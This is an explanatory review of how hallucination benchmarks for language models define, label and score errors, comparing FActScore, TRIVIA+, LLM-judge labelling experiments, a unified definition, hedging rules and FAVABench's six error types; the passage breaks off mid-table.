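# Fine-grained hallucination benchmarks and taxonomies for language models: how categories proposed since 2024 compare

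## What a hallucination benchmark consists of

Large language models learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to write new text. Some of what they write is false, goes beyond the document supplied with the question, or describes books and people that never existed. Researchers call such statements hallucinations, a term from psychology for a perception without a stimulus. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) justify using the term because hallucinated text, like a hallucinated perception, is hard to tell from the real thing at first glance.

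A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring them. Some hallucination benchmarks measure a model by the share of its statements that fail. Others measure a detector, a system that predicts whether, where or how a text goes wrong. For a detector, the texts and human labels are fixed, and the score reflects how well it reproduces the labels. In both uses, a hallucination is a statement that fails the benchmark's test of truth or support, and the word means little apart from that test. In *Mycelium*, a comparative study of these benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) treat hallucination as a property of the input, output, available evidence and unit of judgement together, not of the model alone.

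### The parts

A hallucination benchmark has seven parts. The prompt is what the model receives, and the answer is what it writes back. Annotators check the answer against a reference, such as a supplied document or an encyclopedia. The unit of judgement is the piece of text that gets one label, from a few words to a whole answer. The label set lists the possible verdicts. The annotation rule defines how annotators choose a label and how their votes are combined. The score is a number calculated from the labels.

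*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) had models write short biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) built a dataset called TRIVIA+ from questions with attached documents. The two benchmarks differ in almost every part.

| Part | FActScore | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | a request for a biography of one of 183 people | a question with reference text, from five existing datasets |
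| Answer | by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI | by Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model |
| Reference | English Wikipedia | the attached text, 9,300 characters on average |
| Unit | a single claim | a sentence, then the whole answer |
| Labels | supported, not supported, irrelevant | supported, contradicted, not mentioned, supplementary |
| Annotation rule | set aside irrelevant claims, check the rest in Wikipedia | two to six annotators and a majority vote; the strictest sentence label decides the answer |
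| Score | share of claims that Wikipedia supports | a detector's F1 against the human labels |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real hallucinations that it catches. A very low value of either drags F1 down. Accuracy, by contrast, can be misleadingly high when hallucinations are rare. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) merges six human-annotated datasets into one collection of 6,461 answers. Where the model had a passage to answer from, only about 4% of the words in its answers are marked as hallucinated. A detector that never flagged anything would classify about 96% of those words correctly but have an F1 of zero.

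When merging the datasets, Huang and Lane put every case into one format with four fields: question, context, response and marked spans. Some answers came from models that had no document to work from, so Huang and Lane filled the empty context field with material that GPT-5 retrieved after humans had labelled the answers. Even in the common format, hallucination marks cover 3% of the words in one dataset's summaries and 47% in another's. Huang and Lane think that different guidelines and different models probably both contribute to this gap. The heavily marked summaries come from systems from 2017 to 2020, so the systems' age may explain much of the gap.

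### Whole answers, sentences, claims and spans

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a passage about the Battle of Gettysburg gives the dates, the place and the battle's reputation as the turning point of the American Civil War, but no casualty total. The model's answer has three sentences. Annotators label the first (the dates) and the third (the turning point) as supported. They label the second "not mentioned" because it places the battle near Gettysburg but adds that it resulted in over 50,000 casualties. In TRIVIA+, the worst sentence determines the label for the whole answer, so this answer counts as unfaithful.

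The result for the same answer depends on the unit being counted. Two thirds of its sentences pass. It contains roughly four claims, or single checkable statements (dates, place, casualties, turning point), and three of them pass. An annotator marking spans, the exact stretches of text that are wrong, would mark only the words about casualties.

Min and colleagues settled on the claim, which they call an atomic fact, because they found sentences too coarse. In ChatGPT's biographies of 2023 a sentence held 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. Their score for one answer is

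score = claims that the reference supports / all claims in the answer

and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. That last condition matters more than it may seem. ChatGPT declined about 14% of the requests and scored 58%; with each refusal counted as a zero, the figure would have been 50%. The formula also gives every claim equal weight, and it takes no account of what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

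A person or a model also has to split the text into claims. In FActScore, InstructGPT drafted the list of claims and human annotators revised it. Belikova and Rykov point out that the splitting rule determines the denominator of the score, so claim-based scores from two different rules are hard to compare, even when the checking is identical.

Marking spans avoids the splitting, lets an editor remove the marked words and keep the rest, and gives developers a detailed training signal. However, a span may be a run of characters, a word, a name or a full sentence, and this choice affects the score. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same detector prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the annotation unit and the metric usually used with it.

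### Supported, contradicted, undetermined

A reference can support a claim (by stating or implying it), contradict it, or do neither, which leaves the claim undetermined. TRIVIA+ calls an undetermined claim "not mentioned", while *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training language models entirely on synthetic text, calls it "inconclusive". An undetermined claim may still be true, and a longer document might settle it.

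Scores often reduce the three verdicts to two. *It's All Training* uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label another model's answers, to sort claims into all three groups, but its score is the number of supported claims divided by the total. A claim that Wikipedia refutes therefore lowers the score as much as a claim that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

Whether annotators label a claim contradicted or undetermined depends on how complete they take the reference to be. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI, a model with a search engine. Seven could be identified as errors only by reading a whole page, often because Wikipedia lacked something it should contain if the claim were true. One such claim was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, although neither Wikipedia page mentions the other. Min and colleagues classified these cases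 as contradictions. That seems fair for an encyclopedia with a page on each subject, but the same omission from a short news report would be little evidence against the claim.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Research on automatic summarization has an older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark hallucinated spans in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by journalists and some by four automatic systems. The spans were sorted by where their content came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the document. For example, one system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" when the article mentioned both Khan and the office but did not state that he had held it. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the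 document, as when another system gave the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

Neither "intrinsic" nor "extrinsic" originally implied that the hallucinated statement was false. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, a summary with the words "President Obama" contains an intrinsic hallucination that happens to be true. Because reporters add background knowledge, 77% of the journalists' own summaries contained hallucinations, about the same as the systems' summaries (73% to 79%). But over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false.

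Ji and colleagues later redefined the terms so that an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. Their intrinsic example is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source gives 2019. These definitions are now the usual ones. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) repeats them with the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797. The date is extrinsic because it isn't in the source, though it may well be right.

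Most errors fall into the same category under the 2020 and 2022 definitions, but some do not. "President Obama" is intrinsic for Maynez and colleagues but would be extrinsic for Ji and colleagues, since nothing in the article contradicts it. The Ebola error seems to change from extrinsic to intrinsic, because the year 2021 does not appear in the source excerpt and is therefore extrinsic on a strict reading of the 2020 definition. Some later work departs further from these definitions. For example, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) applies "extrinsic" to text inconsistent with the training data or with reality, which is part of a wider dispute about what a model's output should be checked against.

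### One label or several types

The simplest label set has two members, "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated". Suppose that a short passage on Marie Curie contains only her birth in Warsaw in 1867 and her Nobel Prizes of 1903 and 1911, and that a model with this passage in front of it writes:

> Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1876, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. She told her life story in the memoir *A Life in Pitchblende*. She was the greatest scientist of her age, and she used to hum Polish songs in the laboratory.

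An annotator who accepts only what the passage supports could label five things here "hallucinated". The birth year conflicts with the passage. The statement about the shared prize is true, but the passage does not name the other winners. The memoir does not exist, and its title was invented for this example. The praise is an opinion. The humming is a factual detail that could be true, though it is hard to think of a document that would confirm or refute it.

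If all five cases get the same label, a reader can't tell from the results which kinds occurred, though each has to be checked and handled differently. A checker can spot the wrong year by looking at the passage and fix it by swapping two digits. Checking the prize requires an encyclopedia, and an editor may then prefer to keep the sentence. To show that the book does not exist, someone has to search the catalogues and find nothing, and the only fix is to delete the reference. The praise can't be verified by searching and needs to be reworded as somebody's opinion. A checker may have to give up on verifying the humming, and then cut it or flag it.

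In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) argued for labeling errors by type, using the footballer Lionel Messi as an example. A single source is enough to correct a wrong birthday, but a made-up book called *The Messi Diaries* requires a thorough check across several sources. A taxonomy, meaning a set of defined error types, records this difference. Most detection systems at the time only classified text as factual or not factual, or concentrated on wrong names and dates.

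Error types only work if each labeled unit is small enough to contain just one error. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset, labels spans rather than whole answers because a single answer can combine different errors, such as a wrong name and a fabricated source. The first sentence about Curie has the same problem because it contains both a false year and a true addition. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), which uses images as references, the guidelines allow one label per span and forbid annotators from merging unrelated errors.

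### Annotation rules and agreement

Label definitions leave many cases open, so much of what a benchmark's labels mean depends on its instructions to annotators. In TRIVIA+, a fair paraphrase of the document counts as "supported", and so does a statement the annotator knows is false, if the document backs it. A sentence that introduces Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer counts as "not mentioned" if the article omits his title, even though the fact is easy to look up. When two labels seem to fit equally well, annotators choose "contradicted" over any other label and "not mentioned" over "supported".

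Annotators still disagree. In the first round of TRIVIA+, two people labelled each sentence. Two more joined if the first two disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

Raw agreement is a poor guide to the quality of labels, because two people who rarely use the label "hallucinated" will agree on most sentences by luck. Cohen's kappa, the standard measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

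kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 sentences as hallucinated and give the same label to 90. Chance would produce agreement on 82% of sentences (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had marked half the sentences, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.8. Chen and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two annotators) of 0.46 for TRIVIA+ sentences with three independent votes. They call this fair to good and attribute it to the difficulty and ambiguity of the material.

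## Which reference an answer is judged against

The invented answer about Marie Curie includes one true statement that goes beyond the supplied passage, that she shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. This statement fails the test of source faithfulness, which requires the supplied document to support every statement, but passes the test of factual correctness, which requires that no statement be false about the world. Benchmarks of both kinds use the term "hallucination" for a failure.

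Faithfulness to a document suits tasks such as summarization. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what is in the contract, and a true remark about contract law could mislead them if it looks like one of the clauses. Faithfulness is also easier to check, because the annotator needs only the document. But documents contain errors, and a model that repeats them gives an answer that is faithful but false. Factual accuracy suits general questions, because people who ask them usually have no document in mind and want a true answer. To check that answer, annotators have to search for evidence, and their verdict can change when the facts change. Some benchmarks, such as HalluLens, use the model's training data as a third kind of reference.

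### Two formulas and the case where they part

The two requirements are easy to confuse in tests of hallucination detectors. Researchers usually take an existing set of questions with short reference answers, often just a name or a date, and have a model answer the questions in its own words. Software compares each answer with the reference answer and labels it as hallucinated or not, and the detectors have to predict those labels. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied what such labels measure. They write the two criteria as formulas that give 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 otherwise:

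y_faith(a, R) = 1 if answer a contains a claim c such that R ⊭ c

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if answer a contains a claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or such that c is verifiable and not true

R is the set of reference answers. "R ⊭ c" means that R does not give enough evidence for the claim c, and "R ⊨ ¬c" means that R contradicts it. A claim is verifiable if it is specific, like a date, a name or a number. A single bad claim satisfies either formula, even if the main answer is correct. Four cases show how the formulas compare.

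| Question and reference | Model's answer | Faithfulness label | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France? Paris | Paris | 0 | 0 |
| Capital of France? Paris | Lyon | 1 | 1 |
| Capital of France? Paris | Paris, founded in 1887 | 1 | 1 |
| Color of a clear sky? Blue | Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean | 1 | 0 |

The labels differ only for the sky, where the answer is correct and adds a true detail that the reference lacks.

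Applied strictly, the formulas also give different results for statements that are not specific enough to verify. The praise of Curie as the greatest scientist of her age fails on faithfulness because the passage does not support it, but it passes on correctness because it is an opinion. The claim that she hummed in the laboratory is a specific detail that nobody can establish as true, so it seems to fail the correctness formula. Under the annotation guide, however, annotators mark such a detail only if they find it false, so it would pass.

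Correctness in this sense still depends partly on the reference. Annotators compared each answer with the reference first and searched elsewhere only when the reference did not settle a claim. An error in a reference answer would therefore carry over into both labels.

### An experiment with 900 answers

To find out how much the choice of reference matters, Valjakka and colleagues drew about 100 questions each from TriviaQA (general trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models from 2024 (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered all 300 questions, giving 900 question-answer pairs. One annotator labelled every pair for factual correctness, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. They agreed on 271 of those 300 (Cohen's kappa 0.808, 95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879).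 The first annotator found hallucinations in 38% of Gemma's answers, 45% of Llama's and 51% of Mistral's.

Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or fails to support, and it barred the use of outside knowledge. The correctness prompt said that a claim does not contradict the reference just because the reference omits it, and gave a short decision tree. The table shows each judge's kappa with the main annotator, with the faithfulness result before the arrow and the correctness result after it.

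| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 → 0.655 | 0.592 → 0.686 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 → 0.591 | 0.463 → 0.623 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
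| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 → 0.483 | 0.376 → 0.607 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

GPT-5.4's judgments changed the most between prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 in which the annotator had found no hallucination. Under the correctness prompt, it wrongly flagged 40 answers and missed 17 hallucinated ones. Claude Opus 4.7's judgments barely changed. Both were among the leading models in spring 2026, so general ability is unlikely to explain the difference. Llama-3-8B is the main exception to the pattern. Under the correctness prompt, it missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers, although all seven judges had passed a check on six simple cases. A longer correctness prompt, with extra rules for unusual references, did not consistently improve the results further.

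GPT-5.4's low figures may come from following the prompt more literally than Claude Opus 4.7 did, rather than from judging badly. The prompt said to flag whatever the reference does not support, and few full-sentence answers say only what a two-word reference supports. Valjakka and colleagues collected no human labels for faithfulness, so their data cannot settle which model applied that criterion better. The data do show that a benchmark designer who wants correctness labels but writes a faithfulness prompt can get almost useless labels from a strong judge.

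The correctness prompt was also longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, which might have helped by itself. As a control, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short correctness prompt and a structured faithfulness prompt, and had GPT-5-mini label all 900 answers under each of the four versions. These are the kappas with the main annotator:

| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
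|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Switching the criterion changed about a third of the labels, whether the prompts were short or structured. Adding structure to the correctness prompt changed only 4% of labels, and the gain of 0.025 could be due to chance. Under the faithfulness criterion, adding structure lowered agreement with the annotator, presumably because the judge then applied the strict rule more consistently.

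To test whether true additions caused the false flags, Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from a set of answers and repeated the labelling under the faithfulness prompt. The share of correct answers that were falsely flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, as 45 answers lost their flag and 4 gained one. Additions therefore account for somewhat more than half of the false flags in this test. Some of the rest may be correct answers that a judge did not recognize because the reference is worded differently.

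These effects are probably larger than in many other settings, because the reference answers were very short, and a document of several pages supports much more of an answer than a single name does. The questions were all in English, and the three answering models were small and are now old. The answers were also short. The models were limited to 96 or 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and 258 of the 900 answers were cut off. Even within this range, longer answers were harder to label. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. The annotator may account for some of that disagreement, since the benchmark labels all come from one person, and a second annotator's labels were used only to measure agreement.

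Older labelling methods did worse than the better judges. Valjakka and colleagues used an entailment model to estimate whether each language model's answer followed from the reference answer. At the standard threshold, it flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator considered free of hallucination. They also tested ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It worked best when only answers scoring below about 0.03 to 0.10 counted as hallucinated, and even then its kappa stayed under 0.5. Several detector papers from 2024 used ROUGE-L labels with thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5. On answers like these, such thresholds would flag many more correct answers than the lower ones, because the answers are longer than the reference, so a detector could score well by recognizing long answers.

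### A single definition with adjustable parts

If a label depends on the criterion, benchmarks need to state theirs precisely. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) proposes one definition with parts that each benchmark fills in. In its opening example, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London." When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true.

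The definition has four parts:

- The reference world, W, contains whatever counts as true for the task. It can be a document, a database, a dated copy of Wikipedia or the state of a game. Formally it is a set of possible states, a set of possible interaction histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules for which combinations are admissible.
- The view function, V(W, x), selects the part of that world that is relevant to the input x and available to the model.
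- The conflict policy, P, determines which source wins when sources disagree.
- The truth function, T(x, c), gives each claim c one of three values: true, false or unknown. It depends on the reference world and the conflict policy.

An output is hallucinated if and only if it contains at least one false claim. In the Holmes case, the conflict policy determines whether the model's reply is false. The reply is false, and therefore a hallucination, if the supplied sentence overrides general knowledge, but true if real-world facts take priority.

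The view function plays a smaller role, since it isn't part of the final test and mainly records what the model had to work with. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that has no documents and names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. The model had no access to the prize records, but its answer is still a hallucination because the records belong to the reference world. The view matters a great deal for fixing the problem, since a search engine might help this model but would not help one that had misread a document.

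The correctness criterion of the 900-answer experiment fits the scheme well. The reference world consists of the reference answers plus general knowledge, the reference answers take precedence in any conflict, and only false claims count. Writing this down would have exposed the mismatch with the faithfulness prompt before anyone ran a judge. The scheme also suits artificial settings such as chess positions, where software can determine whether every claim is true. Liu and colleagues built the HalluWorld benchmark on this principle. The scheme is harder to apply to open questions about the real world because no complete reference world exists for them. For these, Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded source with a version date, and accept that the result measures consistency with that source rather than absolute truth.

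### Does it cover the earlier definitions?

Liu and colleagues' definition counts only false claims as hallucinations, so, taken literally, it doesn't subsume the earlier definitions, although they claim it does. In their own example, someone asks a model for the capital of Freedonia, an invented country in a 1933 Marx Brothers film. The model names a capital and adds that the country has two million inhabitants. According to the retrieved document, Freedonia has no real capital, so the first claim is false. The document has nothing on the population, so the truth value of the second claim is unknown, and it doesn't count as a hallucination.

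Many other schemes would count it, whether as an extrinsic hallucination in the usual sense, as "not supported" in FActScore or as "not mentioned" in TRIVIA+. If the Freedonia answer had contained only the population figure, it would have passed under the unified definition but failed under all of these schemes.

Nonsensical text is a second gap, because it may contain no claim that could be false. Ji and colleagues' survey defines hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source.

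The obvious fix is to treat whatever the source doesn't support as false. A conflict policy alone can't do this, because a claim's absence from a source isn't a conflict between sources, so the change has to be made in the rules of the reference world or in the truth function. Liu and colleagues come close to this in their summarization example, where one rule of the reference world is that a news article gives a "complete and authoritative" description of events. Database researchers call this kind of rule the closed-world assumption. It works for a flight timetable, where a flight that isn't listed doesn't exist.

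With this repair, the unified definition can give the same labels as y_faith, since every unsupported claim now has the value false. But calling these values truth values causes problems. The passage about the Battle of Gettysburg contains no casualty figure, so it supports neither the claim that the battle caused more than 50,000 casualties nor the denial of that claim. The repaired rule therefore makes both false, which is a contradiction. The closed-world assumption as databases use it avoids this by making the denial true, but that is the wrong result for faithfulness, because an annotator would find no support for the denial either.

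Counting unknown claims as false also removes the distinction between contradicting the reference (intrinsic hallucination) and adding to it (extrinsic hallucination). A newspaper article is never complete in the way a timetable is, so a claim's absence from it is weak evidence that the claim is false.

The repair also fits poorly with the idea behind the definition. Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate modelling of the world, and a model that correctly names Curie's fellow prizewinners has not modelled the world inaccurately. They also advise marking a claim as unknown or ambiguous if it cannot be evaluated, instead of automatically treating it as a hallucination.

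A simpler change would keep the three truth values and add a fifth part to the definition, the set of values that count as failures. A correctness benchmark would count only false claims, while a faithfulness benchmark would count both false and unknown claims and could still report them separately. Some benchmarks divide additions further, such as FaithBench, which has a label for benign ones. The definition would then cover most source-based schemes as well as fact-based ones, though nonsense would still need its own rule.

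Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for mistakes that come from a wrong picture of the world, which excludes cases where a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned in training to sound confident anyway. But their formula uses only the claims in the output, so a confident false statement counts whatever its cause. In practice, annotators can apply only the formula, because they see the text and not what led to it.

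### Hedged answers

Some schemes judge a claim on both its content and how confidently the model states it. Suppose a model is again asked for the capital of France and replies, "I'm not sure, but it may be Lyon." The suggestion is wrong, but the model hasn't presented it as a fact.

*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for detectors of hallucinations in Arabic question answering. One of its two datasets, HalluScore, consists of 827 questions with answers from 17 models. Its guidelines classify a fabricated or unsupported claim as a hallucination if the model presents it as fact, while an incorrect response counts as an ordinary error if it comes with uncertainty, hesitation or an admission of ignorance. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025)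 similarly defines a hallucination as a statement that lacks qualifying language and that a human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. In medicine, qualifying language might mean mentioning an alternative diagnosis or advising the patient to see a doctor.

The correctness prompt in the 900-answer experiment treats tone differently. Its decision tree checks whether the main answer conflicts with the reference before it checks for uncertainty. A hedge therefore doesn't rescue a wrong answer, but a model that only admits ignorance passes. Liu and colleagues hold that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and they leave the vaguer one outside their definition unless the model states something testable, such as a probability of 70%. Even then, one wrong outcome doesn't refute a 70% estimate, and a fair test needs many such estimates. Applied to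 three possible replies about the capital of France, the rules give these verdicts:

| Scheme | "Lyon." | "I'm not sure, but it may be Lyon." | "I'm not sure." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness prompt of Valjakka and colleagues | hallucination | hallucination | not a hallucination |
| HalluScore guidelines in Alansari and colleagues | hallucination | error | error |
| Norman and colleagues | hallucination | not a hallucination | not a hallucination |
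| Liu and colleagues | hallucination | outside the definition | no claim to judge |

The best argument for exempting hedged answers is that a hedge changes what the model asserts. "It may be Lyon" gives the reader a guess along with a warning to check it. Norman and colleagues worry particularly about readers who mistake fluent text for expert knowledge, and a plain statement of doubt makes that mistake less likely. Another argument concerns incentives. Kalai and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Liu and colleagues discuss, argue that models learn to guess because the usual grading marks answers only right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know". A benchmark that penalizes a hedged wrong answer as heavily as a confident one gives developers no reason to make models more cautious.

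The argument against exempting hedged claims is that the wrong information is still there. A reader who skims, or copies the answer into a document, may drop the hedge and keep "Lyon". The exemption is also easy to exploit, since a model that opened every answer with "I may be mistaken" could bring its hallucination rate close to zero without getting any more answers right. If standard disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, count as qualifying language, it is unclear whether one at the end of a long answer covers every claim before it. An exemption would have to apply claim by claim, and only when the hedge expresses doubt about that particular claim.

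It is hard to tell how reliably annotators can make this distinction. For HalluScore, Alansari and colleagues report very high kappas, between 0.94 and 0.98, for the answers of the 17 models, but these measure agreement across all judgments of whether an answer is hallucinated. If hedged wrong answers are rare, two annotators could disagree about most of them and still reach a high kappa overall.

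The competition also mixed two labelling rules. The guidelines for its other dataset, the 4,000-question HalluTruthQA, count an answer as hallucinated if it contains one incorrect, fabricated or unsupported claim, with no exception for hedging. For the first of the competition's two tasks, the training and development data combined both datasets, while the test data came only from HalluScore. In the part of that task with new questions but familiar models, the winning system's score fell from 94.1 on the development data to 77.2 on the test. The score is the chance, in percent, that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucinated answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen clean one. Alansari and colleagues attribute the drop to harder questions, since HalluScore's questions were chosen because they tend to trigger hallucinations. The difference in labelling rules may also have contributed,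 but the two causes can't be separated from these results.

An experiment by Norman and colleagues shows how badly automatic scores can handle tone. They put 64 questions about medicine and voting procedures to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, and compared its answers with those of human experts on twelve automatic measures. In medicine, the physician's answers received a considerably higher total hallucination score than the model's, mainly because the software counted many more factual claims per answer. The physician also cited no sources, because doctors don't usually do so when talking to patients. His answers contained far more speculative language than the model's, typically a possible diagnosis followed by a suggestion to run tests. Under Norman and colleagues' definition, such hedges should have counted in his favor, yet his total was still worse. With one physician and an old model,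 this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a hedging rule in a definition has little effect unless the scoring method applies it too.

A benchmark can avoid much of this dispute by giving each claim two labels, one for whether it is true and one for whether the model expressed doubt about it. It can then count confident errors, hedged errors and refusals separately. Anyone who thinks hedged errors should be exempt can leave them out, and a model that hedges everything would be easy to spot because it would express doubt about its correct answers too.

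## Categories by the form of the error

One way to classify false claims is by the form of the error, meaning which part of the sentence is wrong and how an editor would have to repair it. Labels for truth and doubt don't record this. Mishra and colleagues, who used the example of the made-up *Messi Diaries* to argue for typed errors, built the benchmark FAVABench on this idea in 2024. Later researchers have split, merged and rewritten its six types.

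### Six types and an editing test

For FAVABench, Mishra and colleagues define a hallucination as a statement that is incorrect or unverifiable given world knowledge, by which they mean the web documents that a search engine ranks as most relevant. They exclude errors of common sense, arithmetic and logic. After a pilot with nine specialists in language processing, they settled on six types of hallucination, which they illustrate with statements about Lionel Messi.

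| Type | What is wrong | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | one name, date or other entity | Messi was born on June 42, 1987 | change "42" to "24" |
| Relation | a verb, preposition or adjective | Messi acquired Paris Saint-Germain | change to "was acquired by" |
| Contradictory sentence | the whole statement | Messi has yet to captain Argentina | remove |
| Invented | it concerns something that doesn't exist | Messi discovered the "airplane kick" technique | remove |
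| Subjective | it is an opinion, with no fact to check | Messi is the best player in the world | remove or flag |
| Unverifiable | the web neither supports nor contradicts it | Messi enjoys singing to his family | remove or flag |

The first three types all conflict with the evidence, and an editing test separates them. If changing one phrase makes the sentence true, the error is an entity error when the phrase names a thing and a relation error when it connects things. If changing one phrase is not enough, the sentence is contradictory. The last three types have no correct version to substitute, so annotators suggested replacements only for entity and relation errors.

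The test is imprecise because the definitions don't limit which changes count. The captaincy example becomes true if an editor changes "has yet to captain" to "has captained", and that change of verb would make it a relation error. Adding or removing "not" can make almost any false sentence true.

Error counts also depend on convention. In an answer about Sebastian Barry's novel *A Long Long Way*, annotators changed the publisher from Faber and Faber to Viking Press and the publisher's nationality from British to American, so one mix-up counted as two entity errors. In the same answer, they marked a phrase about a literary prize as contradictory but left the rest of that sentence unchanged.

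### What the annotators found

The final benchmark has 200 prompts and 600 answers from ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2, all 2023 models. The researchers wrote some of the prompts themselves, made others from a dataset of structured facts, and took the rest from two public collections of instructions. Twenty students produced about 1,000 annotations, with two students assigned to each answer. Each student had 45 minutes of training and spent about ten minutes on each answer.

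Annotators found at least one error in 59.8% to 70.2% of the answers, depending on the model. Entity errors made up 48.3% of all errors, so the other five types account for just over half, not the "over 60%" stated in the paper's introduction.

An earlier version of the paper, with 300 answers from ChatGPT and one Llama 2 model, breaks the errors down by model.

| Type | Share of ChatGPT's errors | Share of Llama 2's errors |
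|---|---|---|
| Entity | 46.9% | 46.5% |
| Relation | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Contradictory sentence | 12.0% | 14.1% |
| Invented | 4.6% | 23.0% |
| Subjective | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| Unverifiable | 18.7% | 5.1% |

On these figures, Llama 2 invented things far more often than ChatGPT, while ChatGPT made more claims that nobody could check. The models may really differ in this way, but part of the contrast could come from where annotators drew the line between invented and unverifiable claims. Combined, the two types come to 23.3% for ChatGPT and 28.1% for Llama 2, a much smaller gap. The line is hard to draw because both types depend on failing to find evidence. Annotators worked from the top ten Google results for the original prompt, and a search for a footballer's career is unlikely to return a page about his singing, even if one exists.

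### Scoring a detector by type

FAVABench can also test detectors. For every sentence and every type, a detector predicts whether the sentence contains an error of that type, and the benchmark compares the prediction with the human label. Precision and recall are calculated separately for each type, with precision being the number of correct predictions of that type divided by all predictions of it. (The printed formulas also count sentences where the detector and the annotators agree that the type is absent, which could push precision above 1.) Each type's precision and recall give its F1, and the final score is meant to be the average F1 over the six types.

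Mishra and colleagues asked annotators to mark spans but did not score detectors on them, because people mark different words for the same error. Scoring by sentence avoids penalizing a detector over boundaries that people would also disagree on, but it credits some wrong detections. For example, the first sentence of the invented answer about Marie Curie has a wrong birth year. A detector that missed the year but reported "Henri Becquerel" as an entity error would get full credit for that sentence.

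Mishra and colleagues trained a detector called FAVA on about 35,000 passages into which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had inserted errors. FAVA is a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that retrieves Wikipedia passages before it checks a text. The table compares its F1 with that of GPT-4 without retrieved passages.

| Type | GPT-4 on ChatGPT's answers | FAVA on ChatGPT's answers | GPT-4 on Llama 2's answers | FAVA on Llama 2's answers |
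|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 38.6 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| Relation | 16.6 | 25.0 | 60.0 | 34.5 |
| Contradictory sentence | 17.9 | 66.7 | 21.2 | 27.7 |
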